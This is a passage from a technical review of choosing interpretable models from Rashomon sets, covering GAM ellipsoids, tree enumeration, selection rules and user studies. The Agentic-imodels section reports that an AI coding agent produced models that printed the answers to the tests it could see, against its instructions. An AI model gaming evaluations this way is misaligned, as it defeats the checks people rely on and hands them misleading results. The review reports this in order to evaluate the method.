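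They treat each curve as a series of steps, so that a GAM becomes a list of numbers, one for the height of each step. With the positions of the steps fixed, the penalized training loss is shaped like a bowl, and the best GAM is at the bottom. The models within the tolerance form a rounded region around it, which the researchers approximate with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere):

> (ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

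Here ω is the list of step heights, c is the center of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q determines its shape. The algorithm starts from the best GAM and the curvature of the loss there. It then adjusts c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, with a heavy penalty whenever a model sampled from inside it exceeds the allowed loss.

For example, a model might have two heights, 0.5 for older patients and 1.5 for high glucose, and Q might multiply the squared change in the age height by 4 and the squared change in the glucose height by 100. Raising the age height to 0.8 gives 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, so the new model is in the ellipsoid. Raising the glucose height to 1.7 instead gives 100 × 0.2² = 4, so that model is outside it. With these invented numbers, the age height can change much more than the glucose height before the model leaves the ellipsoid.

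Zhong and colleagues also need to vary the positions of the steps, since fewer steps make a curve easier to read. Merging two neighboring steps means requiring their heights to be equal. This takes a slice of the ellipsoid, which is itself an ellipsoid. Calculating the slice takes less than a thousandth of a second, whereas fitting a new ellipsoid took 300 to 1,100 seconds on their data. The shortcut works less well when they merge a large share of the steps.

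Once the team has the ellipsoid, it can draw any number of GAMs from it. In a model of intensive care patients, for example, the curve for a measure of lung function dipped suddenly at around 330. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 GAMs and found the dip in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the curve jumped up there instead. Only about 0.012% of the patients fell in that step, so the data barely constrained its height. A clinician who saw just one of these GAMs might have looked for a medical reason for the dip.

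The same study fitted GAMs to many random subsets of the data, but the resulting models were too similar to show the full extent of the region. As with trees, retraining is a poor way to see the range of available models.

### PRAXIS step by step

Exact enumeration of trees becomes very slow when there are hundreds of inputs. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method that gives up the guarantee of finding every tree in exchange for speed. The method, PRAXIS, relies on a fast algorithm that builds one good tree for any group of cases. (Heile and colleagues call it a proxy algorithm, but it is unrelated to proxy measures of interpretability.) For each possible first question, the fast algorithm completes the tree greedily, adding one question at a time and never going back. It then keeps the first question that led to the best tree and repeats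 the procedure in each of the two resulting groups.

With the threshold of 252 from the earlier example as its budget, PRAXIS works as follows:

1. It checks whether a single leaf would fit the budget. If half of the 1,000 patients relapse, a leaf that predicts relapse for everyone scores 500 + 10 = 510, so it does not.
2. It tries each yes-or-no input as the first question and runs the fast algorithm on both resulting groups. Suppose "Does the patient have anxiety?" gives subtrees that score 130 on the left and 115 on the right. The total is 245, so PRAXIS keeps the question. If another question gives 140 and 118, the total is 258 and PRAXIS drops it.
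3. For each question it keeps, PRAXIS gives the left group whatever budget the right group's estimate leaves over, here 252 − 115 = 137. It then applies the whole procedure to the left group to find subtrees that score at most 137.
4. Suppose the best of these scores 128, which is better than the estimate of 130. The right group now gets 252 − 128 = 124. If the search there turns up a subtree that scores 112, the left group can have 252 − 112 = 140, so PRAXIS searches it again with the larger budget. It stops when neither budget grows any further.
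5. It combines left and right subtrees whose scores add up to at most 252. The best pair here scores 128 + 112 = 240.

PRAXIS can discard valid trees in step 2 because it assumes that the unfinished parts of a tree will be about as good as what the fast algorithm can build. If the left group of the rejected question really had a subtree that scored 131, the total would have been 249, and PRAXIS would have lost a valid tree. Every tree it does return is within the budget. TreeFARMS assumes that unfinished parts will be perfect, so it never discards a valid tree, but it has to explore many that don't belong in the set. A team that worries about missing trees with PRAXIS can raise the budget or use a stronger algorithm for the estimates, though both take more time.

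Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with the exact methods at a tolerance of 3% and a maximum depth of 5. They stopped any run that needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. The table gives the time and peak memory for five of their data sets.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB |
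| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 553 s, 28 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 0.28 GB | 34 hours, 22 GB | Did not finish |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min, 29 GB | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 22 GB | Did not finish | Did not finish |

The advantage is largest when there are many inputs. Churn and Madeline have similar numbers of cases and inputs, yet PRAXIS needed about 85 times as much time and 100 times as much memory for Madeline as for Churn, so the size of a data set is a poor guide to the time and memory required. SORTeD was slower than TreeFARMS on the diabetes data, which have many cases and few inputs, though it was faster in the tests Arslan and colleagues ran.

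Heile and colleagues measured how much of the set PRAXIS recovers on 22 data sets for which they could also compute the full set. With the larger of two leaf penalties, PRAXIS found 100.0% of the trees on 20 of them, after rounding, and at least 99.4% on the other two. With the smaller penalty, which admits larger trees, the lowest average was 98.4%. On two of the hardest data sets, none of the trees returned by RESPLIT, an older approximate method, belonged to the set. PRAXIS also found the best tree on every data set where the researchers could check, which matters because the threshold depends on that tree's score.

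These shares are high enough that the missing trees will rarely matter to a clinic. But every tree counts equally in them, so they don't show whether the most readable tree is missing. They also come from problems that an exact method could finish, and the share could be lower on problems like Higgs.

All three tree methods require yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to convert a variable such as age into questions like "over 65?" before the search begins. If "over 60?" is not among those questions, no tree can split on it.

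### The tolerance on real credit data

Choosing a tolerance is harder when the candidates take different forms, because a 5% tolerance on a tree's score is not equivalent to a 5% tolerance on a GAM's loss. The team then has to compare the candidates on a common measure, such as held-out accuracy.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a useful example. The credit-scoring company FICO released data with 23 inputs about people's credit history for a competition in explaining black boxes. The task is to predict who will default on a loan. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for these data. The researchers trained seven kinds of model and tested each on ten folds (different held-out portions of the data):

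| Model | Average test accuracy | Spread over the folds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.020 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.023 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | 0.023 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.024 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 0.720 | 0.029 |
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.017 |

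They also report a single tree with 7 leaves and about 72% test accuracy, and a sparse GAM with 11 inputs and 72.3% test accuracy. The algorithms found them in 8.1 and 3.15 seconds, respectively. The most accurate model in the table is interpretable, so a lender would not have to give up accuracy to get a model it can read. But it might still prefer the tree, because people can trace its decisions by hand.

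The tolerance determines whether the tree is a candidate. With a tolerance of 0.01, the cutoff is 0.728, and only the additive risk model and logistic regression pass. With a tolerance of 0.02, the cutoff falls to 0.718, and everything in the table passes except the random forest, including the tree and the sparse GAM. This small change in tolerance could therefore change which model the lender finally chooses.

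The data give little support for such a fine distinction. The tree is about 0.018 behind the best model, less than the typical variation of about 0.02 between folds. Even if the folds did not differ, an accuracy of 73% measured on 1,000 held-out cases would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The best of several models was also probably somewhat lucky on the test cases, which makes a threshold based on its score slightly too strict for the others. Rudin recalls that machine-learning papers used to report many improvements this small, and that researchers suspected some of them came from slightly different data preparation or from repeated runs.

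The models may still differ in accuracy. Some folds are easier than others for every model, so a better test is to subtract one model's accuracy from the other's within each fold. The ranking would be fairly secure if the additive risk model beat the tree by about 0.018 on every fold, but not if it won by 0.05 on some folds and lost on others. The published averages and spreads are consistent with both possibilities, and Rudin and colleagues report only one approximate test figure for the tree.

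The tolerance should therefore be at least as large as the uncertainty in the comparison, but small enough that the team could accept the loss if it were real. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a true difference of 0.018 in accuracy would mean 1,800 more wrong predictions. The team should also set the tolerance before it sees which models pass, so that it can't choose a value that admits its favorite.

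The choice of model can matter a great deal even when the candidates are equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss grew. Scrambling the share of available credit that a person is using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of the additive risk model. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. The reasons for refusing the same applicant could therefore differ considerably between these models, much as Breiman's three equations imply different things about which variables matter.

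### What more candidates cannot supply

However the team fills the set, every candidate uses the inputs, training cases and form of model that somebody chose beforehand. Even in a complete list of trees built on the clinic's raw codes, no tree would have "has anxiety" as a single input. Similarly, every accurate model of the pneumonia data may have learned the same misleading pattern about asthma.

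Good held-out accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model will perform under conditions that the held-out cases don't cover. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes experiments with neural networks for images, language and clinical risk. The researchers trained several versions of each network, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the versions did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, using inputs such as blurry or pixelated images, or medical images from a different type of camera. The versions differed much more on these tests, sometimes by ten times as much. Small trees may vary less than large networks, but a clinic that plans to use its tree at a second hospital has the same reason to test each finalist on that hospital's records.

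D'Amour argues that people can solve this by setting up the problem better, but not by averaging the models. This work is mostly design, and it includes stating more precisely what the model must do, building in subject knowledge as constraints or extra inputs, and collecting better data.

A complete list can at least show when that work is necessary. Suppose TreeFARMS gives the clinic every tree within its tolerance and the psychiatrists reject them all. Training more trees of that depth on the same inputs would be pointless, so the clinic has to relax the tolerance, allow another form of model or change the inputs. If the rejected trees had instead come from 200 random restarts, the search might simply have missed an acceptable one.

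## Picking the most interpretable candidate

Once the clinic has a set of accurate candidates, it still has to choose one. It can rank them by a proxy measure of interpretability or test them with the people who will use the model. It makes sense to start with the proxy measure because it takes almost no effort, while testing takes up users' time.

### Choosing on a plot of accuracy against size

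The team measures each candidate's held-out accuracy and a proxy for interpretability, such as its number of leaves, and plots one against the other. It then drops every candidate for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, it would drop a tree with 7 leaves and 79% accuracy if another had 5 leaves and 80% accuracy. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier, along which the team can gain accuracy only by accepting a larger model. The R package in *pared* (2025) automates this step.

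The frontier usually contains several models, so the team needs a rule for choosing among them. For example, in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) used a program to search for formulas that describe how the stress in a piece of aluminum changes as it stretches (x is the strain). R² measures how well each formula fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

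| Terms | R² | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 63.3e^(−x) |
| 5 | 0.529 | 78.8 − 285x |
| 6 | 0.733 | 74.9 cos(7.78x) |
| 8 | 0.750 | 71.2 cos(x / (x − 0.277)) |
| 10 | 0.770 | 147 cos(8.58x − 0.429) − 71.5 |
| 11 | 0.836 | −428x + 428 cos(0.0711 log x) − 324 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 428 cos(3.31x − 0.0751 log(1.16x)) − 320 |
| 18 | 0.970 | 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1 |

All eight formulas are on the frontier, and sensible selection criteria give different choices. A limit of 10 terms selects the formula with 10, while a tolerance of 0.05 below the best R² selects the one with 15. A third criterion is to stop where the curve of fit against size flattens. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) recommends plotting held-out fit against the number of rules to find this point, since beyond it extra rules add little. Here the curve flattens after 6 terms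 but climbs steeply again after 10, so stopping at the first bend would give an R² of only 0.733.

A fourth rule is to subtract a fixed penalty per term from each formula's R² and pick the formula with the highest result. With a penalty of 0.02 per term, the winner has 15 terms, and with 0.03, it has 6. The formulas with 8, 10 and 11 terms don't win under any penalty, because each lies below a straight line between two others on the plot. A team that only varies the penalty will therefore miss them, even if one of them would have suited it best.

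The chosen model often seems to depend on the selection rule and the unit of measurement. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) applied eight selection rules to 96 published frontiers that compare the error of AI models with a resource such as computing power. The rules chose a median of five different models per frontier. On the typical frontier, 62.5% of the models could not be chosen under any fixed penalty per unit of the resource. One rule in current use changed its choice on 94 frontiers when the unit changed, for instance from seconds to milliseconds. None of these frontiers measures interpretability, but the same arithmetic applies. A tree of yes-or-no questions with 5 leaves has 9 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, so a penalty of 0.01 per node is nearly twice as heavy as 0.01 per leaf.

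The best-known convention is Breiman's one-standard-error rule, which *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes as choosing the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the best model's. If the clinic's best tree gets 80% of 1,000 held-out patients right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the clinic would take the smallest tree above 78.7%. The same paper acknowledges that no principle singles out one standard error, just as none singles out the 5% level in significance tests. I(M) can't determine the threshold either, because it doesn't measure how much accuracy a simpler model is worth. As with the tolerance, the clinic should write down its rule before looking at the plot.

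The plot's usefulness also depends on how well its proxy, size, measures interpretability. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out that size often tracks how hard a formula is to understand but doesn't account for what the formula means. Most readers would probably find the 8-term formula in the table, which divides x by an expression containing x, harder to picture than the 10-term one.

### The objective and the score of Lage and colleagues

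In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues measured interpretability directly with people instead of choosing a proxy for it. Their objective, p(X|M) · p(M), multiplies how well a model fits the data by how interpretable people find it, and both factors need a definition.

For the fit, a model pays no penalty until its error rate reaches a limit, because experts often just want a model to be good enough. After that the penalty grows slowly at first and then in a straight line:

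> p(X|M) = (1/Z) × exp(−C × L(y)), where y is the model's error rate
>
> L(y) = 0 if y ≤ (1 − β)e
>
> L(y) = (y − (1 − β)e)² / (4βe) if y is between (1 − β)e and (1 + β)e
>
> L(y) = y − e if y ≥ (1 + β)e

Here e and β determine where the penalty begins and how gradually it sets in, C determines how harsh it is, and Z is a scaling constant. With e = 0.25 and β = 0.2, for example, a tree with 18% errors has a penalty of 0, one with 25% errors has 0.0125, and one with 35% errors has 0.10. In practice the researchers discarded every model below the accuracy threshold, so the sloping part of the curve had no effect on their results.

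For interpretability, they timed people on a simulation task. Faster is better, up to a cap that removes outliers:

> HIS(x, M) = T − (average response time for case x with model M), or 0 if that average is above T
>
> p(M) is proportional to the average of HIS(x, M) over typical cases

HIS stands for human interpretability score and T is the cap. Suppose T is 60 seconds. If nurses take 10 seconds for a patient without anxiety, who needs one question, the score for that patient is 50. If they take 30 seconds for a patient who needs four questions, the score is 30. If three quarters of patients need only one question, the tree's average is 45. A tree can score well if nurses are quick with the common kinds of patient, even if they are slow with the rare ones.

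Wrong answers do not lower this score, so a tree that leads people to guess quickly would score well. That probably mattered little in the study, where people's accuracy stayed above 85%, but a clinic should also require a minimum share of correct answers. Lage and colleagues chose simulation because they had no particular use of the model in mind, and note that a team could substitute another task, such as finding errors.

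### Deciding which model to test next

To find a good tree after testing only a few, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates results for untested items from the results for similar ones and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same inputs to about the same degree. If people were quick with one tree, the method predicts that they will be quick with similar trees, and its predictions for other trees are less certain.

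The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

> μ(M) − κσ(M)

where μ(M) is the predicted response time, σ(M) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ says how much weight to give the uncertainty. The researchers found that κ = 1 worked well. Suppose tree A has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 9. The values are 18 and 15, so B comes next. B is probably slower than A, but little is known about it and it could turn out to be much faster. After the test, the method updates its predictions for B and for the trees that resemble it, and the cycle starts again.

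This measure of similarity is crude. A short tree and a long one can depend on the same inputs to the same degree, in which case the method predicts that people will be equally fast with both. The researchers list better measures of similarity as future work.

### What the simulations showed

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations that used a proxy in place of the human score. They used four proxies: average path length, average number of distinct inputs on a path, number of nodes, and number of inputs in the whole model. For each pair, they found the best model by one proxy and checked its rank by the other. Sometimes that model ranked far down the list. A team that optimizes the wrong proxy can therefore miss the model it would have preferred.

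The researchers then tested whether a rough estimate of the right proxy is better than a precise measurement of a wrong one. They recomputed each proxy on a small sample of cases instead of 1,000 and checked how far the true best model fell in the ranking. When they computed the right proxy on a few dozen cases or fewer, the best model often fell less than it did under a wrong proxy computed on all 1,000. This held on every data set, though neural networks needed more cases than trees did.

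That result is the main argument for testing people, since they can only work through a few cases. But it accounts for only one source of error. A path has the same length no matter who counts it, while two nurses will take different amounts of time on the same patient, and the same nurse's time will vary during the day. This variation is bound to reduce the advantage of the right measure.

In a last set of simulations, the researchers let their method choose ten models to evaluate and compared the best of them with the best of ten random picks. The method did better with all four proxies on all three real data sets.

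### The tests on people

The human experiment used the mushroom and census trees that had passed the accuracy thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80, respectively. Participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, nine for the mushroom trees and seven for the census trees. The same people took part in all ten rounds. In each round they answered eight questions about one tree, and their average time determined which tree came next. For comparison, they then took two more quizzes on trees that were best by a proxy.

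Average response times fell over the ten rounds. Practice is unlikely to explain this, because one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about 2 seconds faster. The method had no access to the proxies, but the trees it chose scored well on some of them. Its trees for the mushroom data had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and its trees for the census data used the fewest inputs. Lage and colleagues take this to suggest that people need different kinds of simplicity for different data sets.

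I(M) may well vary in this way, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The differences in response time were not statistically significant. Each data set also had only one run, with a different number of people in each, so the two outcomes could differ because of where each search started.

The final response times in the human search were also about the same as those for the trees that scored best on a proxy, so the search did not clearly beat the proxies. This suggests a shorter procedure, which the researchers did not test. They would find the best tree by each of the four proxies and give readers only those four. This would take four quizzes instead of ten and still let people decide which kind of simplicity matters.

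### Noise, cost and what speed leaves out

The researchers first hoped to use crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question (standard error about 3.0) with a tree that had medium-length paths, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds (standard error about 2.3) with a tree that had long paths. The pilot was too small to detect a difference of a few seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-second difference, it would have needed four to five times as many people per tree. Even with only as many people per tree as in the pilot, a full search would have cost about $1,000.

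Much of this noise came from comparing different people, some of whom are faster than others. When the same people test every tree, those differences cancel out, which is why the smaller study with researchers had less variance. Lage and colleagues conclude that such studies should recruit the people who will use the model, since they know the task and are likely to be more patient. For the clinic, this means having the same nurses test every tree. It also means not relying on the published results, because machine-learning researchers read decision trees far more often than nurses do.

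Another problem with speed as a measure is that people can follow a tree quickly without noticing a mistake in it, as with the swapped answers in the clinic's tree, or learning anything from it. The paper itself cites a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

The threshold makes this worse because accuracy above it has no effect on the search, which can then move toward trees that barely pass. A mushroom tree at the threshold of 0.95 misclassifies one mushroom in twenty, although the search could also reach a tree that classifies all of them correctly. People who pick mushrooms to eat would surely spend a few more seconds reading the more accurate tree. In a case like this, the tolerance should be much tighter, even if that leaves fewer trees to choose from.

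### Learning one person's idea of simplicity

Lage and colleagues trained all the candidates before anyone saw one. People's judgments can also influence which models the computer produces. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) took a first step toward this in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They surveyed people about mathematical formulas, fitted one simple equation for everybody to predict how interpretable a formula is, and used it to guide the search for new formulas.

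*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes ML-PIE, a follow-up method that learns a separate measure of interpretability for each user. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 256 formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. Meanwhile, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A small neural network learns from these clicks to score formulas based on six properties, such as size and number of distinct variables. The algorithm favors formulas that are accurate and that the network scores highly. After 50 generations, or about ten minutes, the user gets a frontier of formulas to choose from.

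The network learns by reducing this loss:

> loss = l × (s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are its scores for the two formulas, and l is −1 if the user prefers the first and +1 if they prefer the second. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 but the user prefers the first formula, the loss is −1 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.4. Training reduces the loss by raising the first score and lowering the second. To make good use of each click, ML-PIE shows the user the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by scoring a formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the scores vary.

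Sixty-one engineering students tried ML-PIE on data about house prices in Boston, loan applications in Germany, or both. They then compared formulas from their own session with equally accurate ones from searches guided by the 2020 equation or by size alone, without knowing which was which. They had no real preference among the simpler formulas. Among the more complex ones, they preferred their own to those from the 2020 equation by about 15% on the Boston data and 10% on the German data. They also preferred their own to the size-based formulas by 20% on the Boston data, but preferred the size-based ones by about 7% on the German data. The researchers point out that even the more complex German formulas were quite simple, so size was enough to guide the search.

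Personalization also raised the average test error at the midpoint of the Boston frontier to 28.9, compared with 25.0 for the 2020 equation and 24.2 for size. This is probably because the network's scores are noisy and keep changing during the search.

The rankings learned from two students differed by only about 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is what a random ranking would give, although some pairs differed much more. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), by contrast, preferences among good GAMs varied substantially from person to person. The students also did not know what the variables meant. They were judging whether x₁₂ − max(x₁₂, x₅) looks simple, which is very different from judging whether a reason for refusing a loan makes sense.

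In a later test with fewer participants, people tended to prefer the formulas from the non-personalized searches. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) repeated the blind comparison with 42 students. They gave only about 50 answers per session, compared with about 100 in the 2021 study, and the network often predicted their choices incorrectly. The researchers had also replaced the six properties with a more general description of formulas, which takes more answers to learn. Either change could explain the result. For a clinic, a shared measure is therefore the safer default, and a personalized one is only worth trying if each user will make about a hundred comparisons.

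### Replacing people with computers

Because human tests are slow and noisy, researchers have recently looked mostly for substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) study policies, which are models that choose an action at each moment, for example in a video game. They first rewrite every policy as a plain program that does one simple operation after another. They then use the time the program takes to make one decision, instead of a person's response time, to estimate the work of simulating it, and its size in bytes to estimate the work of reading all of it. In the clinic, the first measure suits the nurses, who follow one path through the tree, and the second suits the psychiatrist, who reads the whole tree.

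Unlike a leaf count, these two measures apply to trees, linear models and small neural networks. The rewriting was essential because without it, models of the same type took almost the same time to run, whatever their size. Kohler and colleagues measured about 40,000 policies and found that no type offered the best balance of performance and interpretability on every task, so a team can't assume in advance that trees will be the best choice. The measures agree with the broad results of earlier user studies, which is enough evidence for using them to compare types of model but not to rank twenty similar trees. They also don't capture whether variable names make sense to a reader, since a computer runs a model just as fast whether an input is called "variable 17" or "has anxiety".

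The most ambitious successor, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), gives the simulation task to a large language model (LLM). It uses 200 tests based on earlier experiments with people. In a typical test, the LLM is given only the printed form of a model fitted to artificial data, such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and must work out the model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The right answer is 5.97. A model's score is the share of tests the LLM passes. An AI coding agent then repeatedly rewrites the learning algorithm, trying to improve both this score and the accuracy on 65 data sets.

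Nine runs produced 467 new kinds of model, some of them much better than existing ones on the two measures together. The most accurate existing method, a neural network called TabPFN, passed 17% of the tests the researchers held back from the agent. One of the new models was nearly as accurate and passed 71%.

There are two reasons not to use this score as it stands for the clinic's choice. First, some of the agent's models printed the answers to the tests the agent could see, even though its instructions forbade this, and those models did much worse on the held-back tests. Second, the model that passed 71% prints a straight-line effect for each input but makes its predictions with a more complicated curve. A reader who follows the printout is simulating something slightly different from the model, which makes the printout a post hoc explanation. Singh and colleagues meant their models for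 AI agents that analyze data, and they say it is unclear how well the score reflects what people can understand.

An LLM can also pass a simulation test without using what it has been shown. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so an LLM that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several data sets, LLMs scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behavior, and adding explanations changed their answers only a little. When the researchers hid the class names to prevent LLMs from succeeding without explanations, the highest-scoring explanation was one that only revealed the names.

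An LLM that knows some psychiatry could often guess which patients a tree labels high risk without looking at the tree. The artificial data in *Agentic-imodels* make such guessing harder, but a clinic's own records would not. To check for it, the clinic can first have the LLM guess the labels without seeing the tree, and can include many patients for whom the tree's prediction is wrong. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence of the tree's interpretability. If several trees produce a similar improvement, the nurses can test those trees.

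## Letting users choose among good models

A team can also let the people who will use a model choose it from a set of good ones. Rudin and colleagues argued in 2024 that this removes the "interaction bottleneck", their term for a practical obstacle to fitting interpretable models.

People rarely know in advance everything they want from a model, but they notice flaws when they see them, and a readable model makes flaws easier to see. In Rudin and colleagues' experience, users are seldom happy with the first model an algorithm produces. Suppose a psychiatrist at the clinic finds that a tree predicts less relapse for patients with more hospital stays. A standard algorithm cannot take that objection directly, so somebody has to turn it into a constraint, add it to the optimization problem and fit a new tree. If the new tree has another flaw, they have to repeat the process.

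If the clinic has already computed its Rashomon set, it doesn't need to run a new optimization. A program loops through the stored trees, drops those in which more stays lower the risk, and shows the psychiatrist the rest. Computing the set takes much longer than fitting one model, but Rudin and colleagues report that it takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) describe this as searching instead of optimizing. They consider it a workaround for requirements that are hard to put into a formula or that keep changing, and would still optimize directly where feasible.

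The argument assumes that people can navigate a large set of models. Rudin and colleagues think they can do so easily, even with hundreds of millions of models, if a tool organizes the models well. There is little evidence for this yet.

### Browsing 1,365 trees with TimberTrek

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that shows a whole set of good trees as one round chart. The tool breaks every tree into its paths, which are rules such as "if there are no juvenile crimes and more than three prior crimes, predict reoffending", and groups the paths by their first question, then their second, and so on. The innermost ring of the chart shows the first questions, and each further ring shows the next ones. A segment is wider if more trees contain a path that begins that way.

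Clicking a segment narrows the chart to the paths that start with that question, and hovering over the end of a path shows the tree it belongs to. Users can filter the trees by accuracy, height, the smallest number of cases in a leaf, and the inputs they use. They can also open several trees side by side, bookmark the ones they like and add a comment explaining why.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data, which together contain 5,384 paths. They imagine a data scientist called Mei, who wants a model to inform bail decisions. The inner ring shows Mei that more than half of the trees start with prior crime, and a search for trees that don't use prior crime finds none. Mei then searches for trees that use neither age nor sex and finds 33, picks one that is accurate and small enough to memorize, and writes down why.

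Mei learns from the search that a small tree can stay within this tolerance without using age and sex, but not without using prior crime. She could not have learned this from a single tree. Leaving out age and sex does not by itself make a tree fair, since other inputs may carry some of the same information. In a second scenario, a developer browses 911 trees that classify cars as acceptable or not. All of them begin with either passenger capacity or the safety score, so the developer keeps two trees that use only those inputs.

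Both users are invented, so the scenarios show what the tool can do but not whether real people choose better trees with it. The tool can't yet handle more than two outcomes, many inputs or deep trees. The evidence for a newer tool, presented in *VAR* (Jin, 2025), is only slightly better. This newer tool draws each model as a dot on a plot of two chosen measures, with color for a third. Five experts tried it and liked it, but Jin collected their comments and did not measure how well they chose.

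### Requiring risk to rise with an input

Filtering a list of trees is simple because the list is finite. With GAMs, the team has to search the ellipsoid that approximates the set of good models. They can use Zhong and colleagues' method to search it for a model whose curves meet a given condition. On diabetes data, Zhong and colleagues required the blood pressure curve to move in only one direction and, separately, required the same of the body mass index (BMI) curve. On data from intensive care patients, they put such a condition on two curves at once.

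For example, a BMI curve with three steps might have heights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the best model, so the predicted risk drops slightly for the heaviest patients. A doctor wants the risk never to fall as BMI rises. The smallest change that achieves this sets the last two steps to 0.85. If the ellipsoid is centered on the best model and its matrix multiplies each squared change in height by 50, the result is 50 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.25. This is below the limit of 1, so the doctor's curve is still in the set of good models.

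If the last step had been 0.5 instead of 0.8, both upper steps would have to move to 0.7. The result would be 50 × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 4, so no model in the ellipsoid would meet the requirement. The doctor would then know that the requirement conflicts with the data and could ask why before insisting on it. Perhaps the heaviest patients get more treatment, as the asthma patients did in the pneumonia data.

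Users can make more specific requests too. The model of intensive care patients described earlier had a sudden jump in its curve for lung function. Zhong and colleagues drew the curve a user might want, without the jump, and confirmed that a model with that curve was in the set.

### A personal model for each user

Users who can choose among models may well choose different ones. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* describes an experiment that gave each person a GAM suited to their taste and tested whether it helped them.

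The models predicted demand for rental bicycles from five inputs: time, temperature, wind speed, weekday, and whether it was a working day. The researchers varied which inputs to leave out, how many interactions to include (1 to 3), how finely to divide the curves (at most 8, 16 or 256 steps), and which curves to force to only rise or only fall. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 92 configurations. All had an R² of at least 0.83, so people could choose among them without losing much accuracy.

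A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from feedback while it is still choosing, decided which model to show next. For each setting, it kept an estimate of how much the user liked it and how uncertain that estimate was. To pick a model, it drew a random value for each setting from its plausible range and showed the configuration with the highest total. For example, if the estimates are 0.4 ± 0.1 for one interaction and 0.2 ± 0.5 for three, one interaction usually wins, but three interactions will sometimes draw a higher value and be shown again. The user rated each model's helpfulness from 1 to 7, and the algorithm converted the rating to +1 or −1 and updated its estimates.

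The researchers recruited 108 people online, all with at least two years of management experience, to play managers of a fictional bicycle company. After a tutorial on reading the plots, everyone looked at various GAMs and rated them. The 53 people in the treatment group then received the model the bandit had chosen for them, while the 55 in the control group received one of the 92 models at random. Each person had to write five insights for the company based on their model, with a bonus for good ones. The researchers gave each insight up to 2 points each for specificity, relevance to the business, and analytical complexity.

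The treatment group ended up with 44 different models. Its participants' insights scored 1.82 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.88 in the control group (p = 0.659). The groups also gave their models almost the same average rating for usefulness, 5.98 and 5.97. Ratings of ease of use and mental effort did not differ significantly either. The difference in perceived helpfulness came closest to significance (p = 0.053).

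### Interpreting the null result

The researchers conclude that people developed distinct preferences, but the 44 different models are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If 53 people each drew one of 92 models at random, they would get about 40 different ones on average, so a bandit that had learned nothing could have produced nearly the same variety.

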